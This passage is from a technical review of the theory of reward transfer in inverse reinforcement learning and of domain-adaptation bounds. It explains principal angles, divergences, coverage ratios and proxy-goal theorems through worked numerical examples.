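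Many realistic environments fail the test, however. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, like the weather or a stock market shock, then observing any number of experts cannot identify the reward. For example, a reward might include a bonus for sunny days. The agent cannot affect the weather, so the bonus changes none of its choices, and observing its behaviour cannot reveal the bonus. For the same reason, a mistake about the bonus does no harm in a new environment unless the agent there can change the weather.

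They therefore also prove a weaker test for transfer alone. Rewards inferred from two environments transfer to a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow the candidate rewards further. One example models a firm's investment decisions with 400 states. Two experts faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Yet the pair passed the weaker test for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6. The shocks there were 15 times as large as in the noisier training environment, but the firm could not influence them in any of the three. A distance that simply added up changes in transition probabilities would have wrongly suggested that the reward would not transfer.

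Neither test distinguishes a tiny difference between subspaces from a large one. Rank counts the nonzero singular values of a matrix (the factors by which it stretches vectors in a set of perpendicular directions), so a value of 0.000001 counts as much as one of 10. Cao and colleagues had already noted that the stability of the answer depends on the size of the second-smallest singular value. Rolland and colleagues warn that errors in estimated transition probabilities easily change the rank, and they give a margin that the singular value must exceed for the test to be trustworthy.

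That margin allows for errors in the transition laws. But the expert's policy is also estimated from a finite number of demonstrations, which is why narrowly passing the test was not enough in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example.

### Principal angles and how to compute them

Principal angles measure how narrowly a pair of environments passes the test. A floor and a wall meet in a line. Their first principal angle is 0°, because both contain that line, and their second is 90°. For a floor and a gentle ramp, the angles might be 0° and 5°.

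In general, the first principal angle between subspaces V and W is the smallest angle between any vector in V and any vector in W. To find the next, one looks for the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on:

cos θᵢ = max ⟨v, w⟩ over unit vectors v in V and w in W that are perpendicular to the earlier choices

For two shaping subspaces, θ₁ is always 0, because both contain the constants. If θ₂ is above 0, they share nothing else and the pair passes the rank test. The angles take four steps to compute:

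1. Write E − γP for each environment as a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, it has 100 rows and 20 columns.
2. Replace the columns of each matrix with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace. Call the results Q₀ and Q₁.
3. Multiply the transpose of Q₀ by Q₁ and take the singular values of the product, largest first.
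4. The arccosine of the i-th singular value is θᵢ.

The calculation needs both transition laws but no reward and no policy, so a developer can do it before collecting any demonstrations.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's first result relates the angles to the more familiar distance between transition laws:

sin θ_max ≤ [γ/(1−γ)] · √(|S|/|A|) · ‖P − P′‖

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle, |A| is the number of actions, and ‖P − P′‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the difference of the two matrices can stretch a vector. Two transition laws that are close enough together therefore have small angles between them. With 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 18. Moving four percentage points of probability at a single state-action pair is then enough to push the bound above 1, which makes it uninformative because no sine exceeds 1.

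The converse is false, because the total variation between the two laws can be large while every principal angle is 0. Suppose the new law moves the same amount of probability from one state to another, whatever the current state and action. Each shaping term then changes by a constant that is the same for every state and action. The subspace already contains the constants, so it doesn't change.

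### Difference that helps and difference that hurts

The main theorems rest on a lemma that ties regret to the distance between two rewards. "Distance" here means what is left after subtracting whatever counts as shaping in the environment at hand:

(σ/2) · distance² ≤ regret ≤ distance² / (2η)

The constants σ and η depend on the environment and on how random the expert is. Because the lemma is two-sided, low regret in one environment implies similar rewards, which in turn imply low regret in another.

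Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that a program infers a reward from two experts and that each expert has a regret of at most ε̂ under that reward.

1. By the left side of the lemma, the inferred reward is within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one in each training environment, apart from shaping.
2. Each environment therefore confines the inferred reward to a strip around the true reward, which runs along that environment's shaping subspace. The inferred reward must lie where the strips overlap. Strips that cross at a right angle overlap in a compact square, but strips that cross at a narrow angle overlap in a long, thin diamond. Its far corner is at a distance of √(2ε̂/σ) / sin(θ₂/2).
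3. By the right side of the lemma, the regret in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

ε = ε̂ / [η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2)]

The angle between the training environments, θ₂, contributes a factor of 1/sin²(θ₂/2), which is 2 at 90°, about 130 at 10°, and about 13,000 at 1°. The formula does not include the new environment's transition law, so if the training environments differ enough, the reward transfers to any new environment.

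With only one expert, no such universal guarantee is possible, but there is a local one. Let M be the largest distance between any two candidate rewards. An inferred reward then has a regret in the new environment of at most

ε = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, M² · sin²θ_max }

where θ_max is the largest angle between the expert's environment and the new one. More demonstrations shrink ε̂ but leave the other term alone. That term covers changes to the reward that were pure shaping in the expert's environment and are no longer pure shaping in the new one, which is what happened to the robot on the wet floor.

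An inferred reward transfers better when the training environments differ more from each other and less from the deployment environment. The two theorems also use different angles. Transfer everywhere requires the second angle, the smallest that can differ from zero, to be large, while local transfer requires the largest angle to be small. Two environments can easily satisfy neither condition, if their shaping subspaces nearly coincide in one direction besides the constants and diverge in another. A single score for how different the environments are would not show this.

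### How loose the guarantees are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out the constants, and they are enormous. Take two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, an even chance of starting in either state, λ = 1, and rewards whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Give the training environments the best possible angle, 90°. The formula then comes to

ε ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ · ε̂

To guarantee a regret of 0.1, the inferred reward has to make each expert optimal to within 8 × 10⁻²⁰. By the paper's formula for sample size, this takes about 3 × 10⁴¹ demonstrations from each expert at 95% confidence. These numbers are so extreme mostly because of a term that grows exponentially with the effective horizon. That term disappears if the expert's randomness follows a different formula, the Tsallis entropy, but the multiplier is still about 2 × 10¹² and the number of demonstrations about 5 × 10²⁹.

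The local theorem is not much more useful. In the same two-state setting, even with perfect knowledge of the expert's policy, it guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if the largest angle is below about 0.14°. These are sufficient conditions for the worst case, and the paper leaves open whether better constants exist. The bound is therefore useless at realistic sample sizes. The angle might still rank environments correctly, but experiments would have to test that.

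Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran an experiment in a windy gridworld, a 6-by-6 grid where the agent moves up, down, left or right and the wind pushes it one cell further with probability β. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, with the same β for both. They tried β values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert, and repeated everything for 10 random rewards. They then optimised the inferred reward in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the four actions swapped around.

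Stronger wind increased the second angle between the experts, brought the inferred reward closer to the true one, and lowered regret in both new environments. The effect was greater with the swapped actions. Transfer also required very many demonstrations, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

The effect is in the predicted direction, but the experiment cannot show that the angle explains it. The difference between the two experts' transition laws is β times the difference between a full north wind and a full east wind, so the total variation between them also rises with β and would have ranked the four wind strengths in the same order. A sharper test would need pairs of environments that the angle and total variation rank differently.

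### Weighing directions by how much they matter

An angle weights every direction in the space of rewards equally, even though some errors in a reward barely affect what the agent does. Villin and colleagues replace the angle with a measure that accounts for this. Their learner can also choose the environment in which it watches the expert next, which makes sense when the environment is easy to change but the expert's time is limited. A robotics lab, for example, can swap a heavy object for a light one more easily than it can hire another skilled operator.

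The two papers use U_P for different subspaces. In the 2024 paper, it is the shaping subspace, which contains the changes to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal. In the 2026 paper, it is the identifiable subspace, which contains the directions that behaviour can reveal and is perpendicular to those it cannot. The 2026 paper also counts rewards in unreachable states among the things behaviour cannot reveal. The nonzero principal angles are the same for both kinds of subspace, but switching from one kind to the other reverses which environment's subspace contains the other's.

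The new measure is based on the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the reward. This second derivative is a matrix, H_P, that captures how sharply the optimal policy responds when the reward changes in a given direction. If the policy responds sharply, a few demonstrations are enough to determine the reward in that direction, but if it does not respond at all, no amount of data will help. Villin and colleagues therefore treat H_P as the information that environment P provides. They add up the matrices of the environments visited so far, compute how much information each available environment has along directions where the total is still low, and send the expert to the one with the most such information.

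After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the newer bound on the worst regret over the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nm). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's older bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. Quadrupling the data cuts the newer bound to about a quarter and the older one to a half. The newer rate does not depend on how many environments are available, though the length of an initial warm-up phase does.

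For an environment outside the training set, the bound has a second part that data cannot reduce:

regret ≤ (a term that shrinks as 1/(nm)) + (a constant) · g⊥(P) · B²

B limits the size of the reward. g⊥(P) is the largest curvature in the new environment along any direction that no training environment reveals. It is zero if the training environments together reveal everything that behaviour in the new one could. Otherwise it is at most the overall curvature times sin²α, where α is the largest angle between the new environment's identifiable subspace and the combined identifiable subspace of the training environments. So g⊥ can be small even when α is large, if the uncovered directions hardly affect the best policy.

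This makes g⊥ a more promising predictor than the angle, but harder to use. Computing it requires the curvature at the true reward. A developer can substitute the inferred reward, but the inferred reward is least reliable in the uncovered directions. The constant in the bound also contains a factor that can grow exponentially. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, this factor is guaranteed to be at most 1 only if sin α is below about 1 in 400,000.

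### What the experiments found

Villin and colleagues built four kinds of training sets, each with 10 deterministic transition laws over 20 states and 5 actions. In "equivalent" sets, all the angles were zero. In "similar" sets, the second angle was zero on average but the largest was 0.98 radians, or 56°. For "uniformly diverse" sets, they searched for laws with the same second angle between all pairs, and for "arbitrarily diverse" sets, they searched for laws with uneven second angles.

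In the equivalent sets, it made no difference which environments the learner chose, and all methods performed similarly. As the sets became more diverse, methods that used expert demonstrations from only one environment stopped improving early. Actively choosing environments helped most in the arbitrarily diverse sets.

After 100 demonstrations, the experimenters tested the inferred rewards on 1,000 new environments with random transitions. The table gives the worst regret over all 1,000, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

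| | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Average second angle in the training set | 0.03 rad (2°) | 0.57 rad (33°) |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

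Within each column, the results support the theory. Ten environments gave much better transfer than one, and choosing well among the ten improved it further. Across columns, however, the sets with the larger average second angle gave much worse transfer, the opposite of what one would expect from using the theorem on two experts as a forecast.

The theorem still holds because it concerns pairs, and ten environments can jointly rule out rewards that no two of them rule out. Rolland and colleagues saw this in a grid with shifting winds, where each additional expert, up to the fourth, narrowed the candidate rewards further. But even a single environment from the uniformly diverse sets led to better transfer than a single one from the other sets (18.18 against 24.36), so the two kinds of sets must differ in some way that the angles between their members do not capture.

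The bottom two rows show that an inferred reward transferred worse than a copied policy when the demonstrations came from only one environment. The usual argument for inferring a reward is that it should transfer better, but here it did so only when the learner had seen the expert under several transition laws.

Another experiment used 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, with rewards for waiting in any of three goal cells. Active choice needed about 20 demonstrations to bring regret down to the level that visiting the mazes in turn reached after 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. Demonstrations of failure like these can be informative, because an expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another.

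In both experiments, active choice worked best without the warm-up that the proofs require. When the learner had to pick all the mazes in advance, it did worse than by taking them in turn. The experiments do not show how well g⊥ would rank new environments, because the results give only the worst regret over the whole test set, not each environment's regret alongside its g⊥.

### Where the assumptions give way

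The transfer theorems assume optimal planning in the new environment, finitely many states and actions, known transition laws, and experts who all pursue the same reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also require every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, and their bound grows with one over the square of that frequency. If the mouse in the earlier example finds its cheese away from the corner in one level out of a thousand, this alone multiplies the bound by at least a million, even though the transition law, and so every angle, is the same in training and deployment. Villin and colleagues do not require a minimum visit frequency.

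The expert must also be random in the way the theory assumes, though small departures do limited damage. In Villin and colleagues' analysis, misjudging how random the expert is by 10% adds an error proportional to 0.1², or 1%, which no number of demonstrations removes. The theory doesn't cover a fully deterministic expert, because such an expert's choices don't reveal how strongly it prefers one action to another.

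Wrong beliefs about the transition law are more serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), both by Skalse and Abate, give negative results on mistaken dynamics. Suppose the robot's floor is dry, but the learner believes it is wet. An expert with the true reward and an expert with the shaped reward behave identically on the dry floor, so the learner draws the same conclusion about both. But the two rewards are not equivalent under the wet-floor law, so the conclusion must be wrong about at least one of the experts. The potential could be 10 or 10 million without changing the expert's behaviour, so the error has no upper limit. The same argument applies to any mistake, however small, that changes the shaping subspace.

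This is consistent with the local theorem, in which a small angle does only a little harm, because the theorem caps how far apart two candidate rewards can be. That cap, M, also limits the potential. How reassuring the theorem is depends on the size of M compared with the differences that matter. In the robot's case, a potential of 10 was enough to outweigh a true reward of 0.1 per step.

Such an error is also hard to notice. If the learner plans with the same mistaken law that it used to infer the reward, the two mistakes cancel and it reproduces the expert's policy exactly, so a test in the original environment would not reveal the error. The error shows only when someone optimises the reward under a different law.

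Another response is to accept that the reward will stay ambiguous and choose carefully among the candidates. Most algorithms return some reward that fits the data, and in the worst case the true reward is the candidate furthest from it. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli propose returning the reward with the smallest worst-case loss over all candidates. This is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every candidate (the Chebyshev centre).

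The safest choice may be a reward that does not fit the data on the expert's behaviour. Suppose an agent must take one of three routes. Under candidate reward A, the left route is worth 10 and the right route 0. Under candidate B, these values are swapped. The middle route is worth 4 under both. No mixture of A and B makes the middle route best, because one of the outer routes is always worth at least 5. But an agent that goes left or right could get 10 less than the best route offers, while an agent that takes the middle route gets at most 6 less. A reward that favours the middle route is therefore the most robust choice, although the expert's behaviour rules it out as the true reward.

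The radius of the ball is the loss that remains possible even with the best choice. When loss is measured as regret in a particular new environment, the radius directly measures how far the demonstrations can be trusted there, while an angle does so only through the constants above. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli instead use the average of the candidates and derive explicit formulas for it. The average depends on how the candidates are weighted, so the developer has to choose a prior over rewards, and no demonstration in the original environment can show whether that choice was right.

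## Proofs from domain adaptation: divergences between distributions

To compute principal angles or distances between transition laws, a developer must know how both environments work, but often the developer has only recordings from the new one, such as camera images, patient files or customer requests. Domain adaptation, a branch of machine learning theory, works from such data. Its main results concern classifiers, which give one answer to each input, so applying them to agents takes extra steps.

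### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a probability distribution over inputs plus a labelling function, which gives the right answer to each input. The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where the classifier will be working. For a spam filter, the source might be the email of current users and the target the email of a new user. The error of a classifier h is the probability that it answers a random input from the domain wrongly. They prove that

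ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the source error and ε_T(h) is the target error. The middle term uses the HΔH-divergence (read "H-delta-H"), where H is the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from:

d(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all such pairs. The last term, the joint error λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

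The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which they disagree.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that share is at most ½ · d(S, T) larger than the share of source inputs on which they disagree.
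3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that share is at most the sum of their source errors.
4. Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

The bound is tight for the mouse that runs to the corner of its maze. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels and 30% of deployment levels, and H contains only two rules, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese". The rules disagree on 1% of training levels and 30% of deployment levels, so half the divergence is 0.29. λ is 0 because "go to the cheese" is always right. The bound for the corner rule is 0.01 + 0.29 + 0 = 0.30, which is exactly how often it fails in deployment. The distance between transition laws was zero in this case, but the HΔH-divergence is positive because it measures how much the rate of disagreement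 between two candidate rules changes from training to deployment.

### Measuring the divergence with a second classifier

Nobody can list every pair of classifiers in a realistic H. Ben-David and colleagues instead estimate a simpler relative, the H-divergence, which compares how often a single classifier answers "yes" in the two domains. The developer mixes unlabelled inputs from both domains and trains a classifier to tell which domain each came from. Then

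estimated divergence = 2 · (1 − error rate on source inputs − error rate on target inputs)

If the classifier mistakes 10% of source inputs for target inputs and 10% of target inputs for source inputs, the estimate is 2 · (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. Random guessing gives 0, and perfect separation gives 2. With an estimate of 1.6 and a source error of 0.05, the bound on target error is 0.85 plus λ, which allows errors on most target inputs.

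The choice of H determines which differences between the distributions affect the divergence. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) points out that the H-divergence is always zero if H contains only "always yes" and "always no", and that it becomes total variation if H contains every possible rule. Suppose someone also repaints the maze walls before deployment. If H includes classifiers that can use wall colour, one of them separates the two sets of levels perfectly, so the divergence rises to 2 and the bound is useless, even though the paint has no bearing on where the cheese is. If the classifiers in H can use only the position of the cheese, the divergence stays at the correct figure of 0.58.

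The estimate also errs in the dangerous direction, by understating the divergence. A badly trained domain classifier makes two domains look more alike than they are. Even a perfect classifier gives only the H-divergence, which in Ben-David and colleagues' analysis is a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence that the theorem needs. Computing a safe upper bound is intractable even for linear classifiers.

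Finite samples add a fourth term to the bound. In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used 1,600 word features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews, the extra term is about 10, although no error can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews per product type. They acknowledge that they have far too little data for the bound to be numerically meaningful, and use it only as a guide to which quantities matter.

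### Other distances between datasets

Three other measures are common:

- The discrepancy distance of Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, detects changes in how far apart two predictors' answers are on average, under whatever loss function the developer chooses, so it also works for numerical predictions. When the loss only counts wrong answers, it coincides with the earlier classifier-based distance, as *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes.
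- Maximum mean discrepancy detects changes in the averages of a large family of features, which a similarity function called a kernel defines.
- Wasserstein distance, which also appears inside the bisimulation metric, detects how much probability has moved and how far.

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, catalogue many more divergences and experimentally compare how well twelve of them predict lost accuracy. People usually apply all of these measures to inputs only, so they don't detect a change in which answers are right.

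### The term that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Suppose a company trains an office assistant in London and deploys it in New York. In British usage, to "table" a proposal is to put it up for discussion, while in American usage it is to set it aside. If 20% of requests in both offices use the word and the requests are otherwise identical, every measure of input divergence is zero. But any rule that looks only at the request gets each of those requests wrong in one office or the other, so λ is 0.2. An assistant that made no errors in London gets 20% of its requests wrong in New York, and the company could not detect this from unlabelled New York requests, however many it collected.

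This is why the joint error λ matters so much for goals. The inputs need not change when people in a new environment want something different, or when they want the same thing but the agent's inputs omit whatever distinguishes it from a proxy. A small λ means that a single rule, which the learner can represent and apply using only its inputs, serves the intended goal in both environments. Whether such a rule exists is a large part of what a developer wants to find out.

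Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that λ is hard to estimate, because doing so requires labelled target data, and a developer with enough of that data wouldn't need to rely on the source classifier. They set λ aside in their experiments because a single classifier that weighs positive and negative words probably works well on reviews of any product. That assumption is reasonable for reviews but much less safe for an agent whose intended goal and proxy goal were nearly indistinguishable in training.

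A few target labels can still help, and Ben-David and colleagues derive how much weight a learner should give them relative to source examples. In an illustration with values close to their review data, source data stop being useful once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, however many source examples are available. That threshold falls as the total gap between the domains grows. The gap includes λ, so the developer still has to guess λ to calculate the threshold.

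### How matching the inputs can hide the goal

The bound suggests a way to improve transfer. A network turns each input into features, which a classifier uses to make its prediction. Training the network so that source and target features look alike reduces the divergence. Many methods do this while keeping the source error low, but they do nothing to control λ.

Zhao and colleagues constructed a case where this goes as badly as possible. Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1.5. A single rule, "yes between −0.5 and 1.5", is perfect in both domains. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every distance between the two feature distributions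 is zero.

But −0.25 and 1.75 now both become 0.75, and the right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The same conflict occurs at every point. The source and target errors of any classifier that uses these features therefore add up to 1, so a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input. The map brought the divergence to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives another example in which matching the features does worse than random guessing, although plain training on the source would have generalised. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) identifies a general reason. Even if the right answer to each raw input is the same in both domains (an assumption called covariate shift), the right answer given the features may differ between domains when the features have discarded part of the input.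 For example, an agent's camera may show the coin in every level, but if its network learned in training that only the end wall matters, its features may not distinguish a level with the coin at the wall from one with the coin elsewhere.

Matching feature distributions must cause errors when the mix of right answers differs between domains. If the mouse's features have the same distribution in training and deployment, it heads for the corner equally often in both. The corner is right in 99% of training levels and 70% of deployment levels, so its training and deployment error rates must add up to at least 29 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that also covers imperfectly matched features, but it gives only about 7 points here. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are fundamentally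 flawed when the mix of answers differs.

Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this when they moved digit classifiers between three image collections with different mixes of digits. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising.

They also prove a bound that replaces λ with the average gap between the two labelling functions. This gap doesn't depend on H and is zero under covariate shift, which makes the assumption easier to state. But measuring the gap still requires correct labels from the target domain.

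### When an agent chooses its own inputs

A classifier's answer to one email has no effect on which email arrives next, but an agent's action helps determine its next state. The agent's inputs therefore depend on its policy as well as on the environment. If a robot has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and each mistake takes it to an unfamiliar state, it has a 63% chance of reaching an unfamiliar state within 100 steps.

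The natural counterpart of the input distribution is the policy's occupancy measure, μ. For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1,

change in return ≤ TV(μ, μ′) / (1 − γ)

where μ and μ′ are the policy's occupancies in the two environments. Take the agent that earned 1 for each step in a kitchen and, at γ = 0.9, spent 0.9 of its discounted time there and 0.1 in a corridor. If a sticking door in the new building changes both shares to 0.5, the total variation is 0.4, so the return can change by at most 4. It falls by exactly that, from 9 to 5. This bound has one factor of the horizon where the simulation lemma has two, because the occupancy already reflects how early deviations affect later steps. However, a developer can compute it only after running or simulating the policy in the new environment.

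The result for one policy also doesn't necessarily apply to another. Suppose an expert never enters a loading dock, and a program wrongly infers a high reward there. The expert's route may have the same occupancy in the old and new buildings, so the divergence is zero. But a policy optimised for the inferred reward would go to the dock.

Proofs about learning from recorded data therefore often use a density ratio instead:

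C = max over (s, a) of μ(s, a) / ρ(s, a)

Here ρ is the share of the training data at each state-action pair, and μ is the occupancy of the policy of interest in the new environment. The data "cover" the policy if C, also called a concentrability coefficient, is finite and not too large. If C is 10, no pair is more than ten times as common under the policy as in the data, so any average error under the policy is at most ten times the average on the data.

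The density ratio is more sensitive than total variation to situations that are rare in training. If one kind of situation makes up 30% of the training data and 60% of the agent's time in deployment, total variation is 0.30 and C is 2. If it goes from 0.1% to 30%, total variation is almost the same, but C is 300. A proxy goal is most likely to survive training when the situations that expose it are rare, so C is the more relevant warning sign. By this bound, a mouse that goes to the wrong place in 0.1% of training levels could do so in up to 30% of deployment levels. If the situation never occurs in the training data, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

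### Reward transfer with coverage and an anchor

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) applies coverage to an inferred reward. The data are demonstrations from an expert in one source environment and recorded transitions, without rewards, from the target environment. The two environments share states, actions and the true reward, but may differ in transition law, discount factor and how much randomness the policy should have. The expert is partly random in a known way, as in most of the work on principal angles.

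With one expert, the reward is determined only up to one unknown potential for each state. Hao and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming an "anchor", a fixed value for the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. In a hospital, for example, one might assume that giving no treatment has a reward of zero in every state. This gives one equation for each unknown, which determines the reward.

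The anchor has to be right, because the demonstrations can't correct it. The robot on the wet floor had a true reward of 0.1 for each step in the kitchen. A developer who correctly assumes that waiting in the corridor is worth 0, but wrongly assumes that a step in the kitchen is worth 1.1, recovers exactly the shaped reward that kept the robot in the corridor. Coverage wouldn't have helped, because the error doesn't come from a lack of data.

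Given a correct anchor, the guarantee requires several density ratios to be finite. The most important for transfer compares the occupancy of the best target policy with the source data: the expert must have visited, often enough, whatever the best policy in the new environment would do. Another compares the same occupancy with the target data. Under these conditions, the squared error in the estimated action values shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. Regret in the target environment is then at most

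[B · √(|A| · κ) / ((1 − γ) · τ · √p)] · (error in the estimated values)

B is the limit on the size of the values, |A| is the number of actions, κ is the density ratio for the target data, τ is the weight on randomness in the target, and p is the smallest probability that the best policy gives to any action. With B = 10, 8 actions, κ = 2, γ = 0.9, τ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the multiplier is 80,000. Because of the square roots, halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data from both environments.

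Hao and colleagues' main contribution is a better estimator. The usual procedure infers a reward from the source data and then plans with it in the target, so any fitting error in the first step carries directly into the second. Their estimator solves both steps as one system of equations, which cancels the leading effect of that error but not the error from estimating the source's transition law.

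They tested both procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps each. Solving the steps together reduced the mean squared error in state values, which the proof controls, from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret, the quantity of interest, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The main experiments vary the amount of source data and the target's randomness, but the shift does not change which transitions are possible, so they do not test whether worse coverage predicts higher regret.

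### A distance between causal mechanisms

Another approach compares the mechanisms that generate the data. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, study classifiers that have to work in several environments, such as hospitals. They describe each environment by its causal kernels. A causal kernel takes the values of some variables and returns a probability distribution over outcomes, for example from a disease to its symptoms. Their interventional kernel distance is

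d(e, e′) = max over sets S of variables of ‖K_S − K′_S‖

where K_S and K′_S are the kernels of environments e and e′ for the set S, and ‖·‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the difference between them can stretch a function. They state the bound

test error ≤ largest training error + L · d(test, nearest training environment) + estimation error

L limits how fast the classifier's output can change as its features change. More data reduces the estimation error, but part of it remains if the features violate the kind of invariance that fits the true causal structure.

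The result and the framework around it rest on several assumptions:

- One of three causal structures generated the data. Either the answer causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, or some inputs cause the answer while a hidden factor affects those inputs, or some inputs cause the answer while a hidden factor affects the answer itself.
- A new environment acts through hidden factors and does not directly rewire the relation between inputs and answers.
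- The data show all the statistical independences that the causal structure implies and no others (faithfulness).
- The training environments differ enough to tell the three structures apart.
- The statistical tests use bounded, well-behaved similarity functions that can distinguish any two distributions.
- The classifier's output changes at a limited rate, and the features depend smoothly on parameters within a bounded range.

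The second assumption is the most restrictive for goals, because it excludes the office assistant's problem, where the same request calls for a different action.

The proof also has a gap. It asserts, without deriving it, that the average change in the features is at most a constant times the kernel distance, and then drops the constant. The constant is needed because without it the penalty for the shift depends on how the features are scaled. Multiplying every feature by 10 and adjusting the classifier to compensate leaves the predictions, the true test error and the kernel distance unchanged, but reduces L, and therefore the penalty, to a tenth. Until someone derives the missing step and keeps the constant, the bound is better read as a conjecture about which quantities matter.

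Unlike input divergences, the distance can detect a change in the right answer to the same input, because the answer is one of its variables. But estimating that change requires answers from the new environment, as λ does. The distance can also be large when the mechanisms are unchanged. On the usual definition, the kernel for the empty set of variables is the overall distribution of the data, so a hospital with older patients but identical medicine would be at a positive distance.

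In their main experiments, Behnam and Wang report accuracy in unseen environments but not how far those environments are from the training ones, so the results don't show whether distance predicts failure. In one experiment, colour matched the label for 90% and 80% of digits in the two training environments and for 10% in the test environment. Their method reached 45.2% accuracy and ordinary training reached 27.2%, while guessing between the two classes would give about 50%.

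## Measures that compare two goals inside an environment

Except for the HΔH-divergence, the measures described so far compare environments, not goals. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of two goals that lead to different behavior only in a new environment. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, when it can reach A. In a new environment where it can't, it picks C, the user's least preferred outcome.

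The alternative is to measure how much return on the intended goal an agent would lose if it pursued the other goal in the environment where it will act. Researchers have done this by sorting levels into classes and by defining distances between reward functions.

### Levels that expose a proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. When the mouse's cheese is in the corner of the maze, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can act optimally for the proxy goal by running to the corner and staying there, without ever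 eating the cheese.

The definitions treat the two goals differently because the question is whether training ever penalises pursuing the proxy. It never does in a non-distinguishing level, but it may in a distinguishing one. If walls seal off the corner but not the cheese, every policy is equally good for the proxy, including one that ignores the cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing even though a wandering mouse might still find the cheese. When C is above 0, some levels belong to neither class. For example, with C = 0.5, a level belongs to neither if pursuing the proxy can lower the return on the true goal, but never by more than 0.1.

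The numbers C, α and β then describe the shift from training to deployment. The shares α and β are now shares of C-distinguishing levels, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Repainting the maze walls does not change any of the three numbers.

### Why a good training score can hide the proxy

Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if α is at most ε, some policy passes training, is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and loses more than β · C of the intended return there. They construct a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and, in the distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than C of the intended return.

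1. On non-distinguishing levels, the policy loses nothing, by definition.
2. On a distinguishing level, it can lose at most 1, because no return lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is at most ε, so it passes.
3. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of levels, so its average loss is more than β · C.

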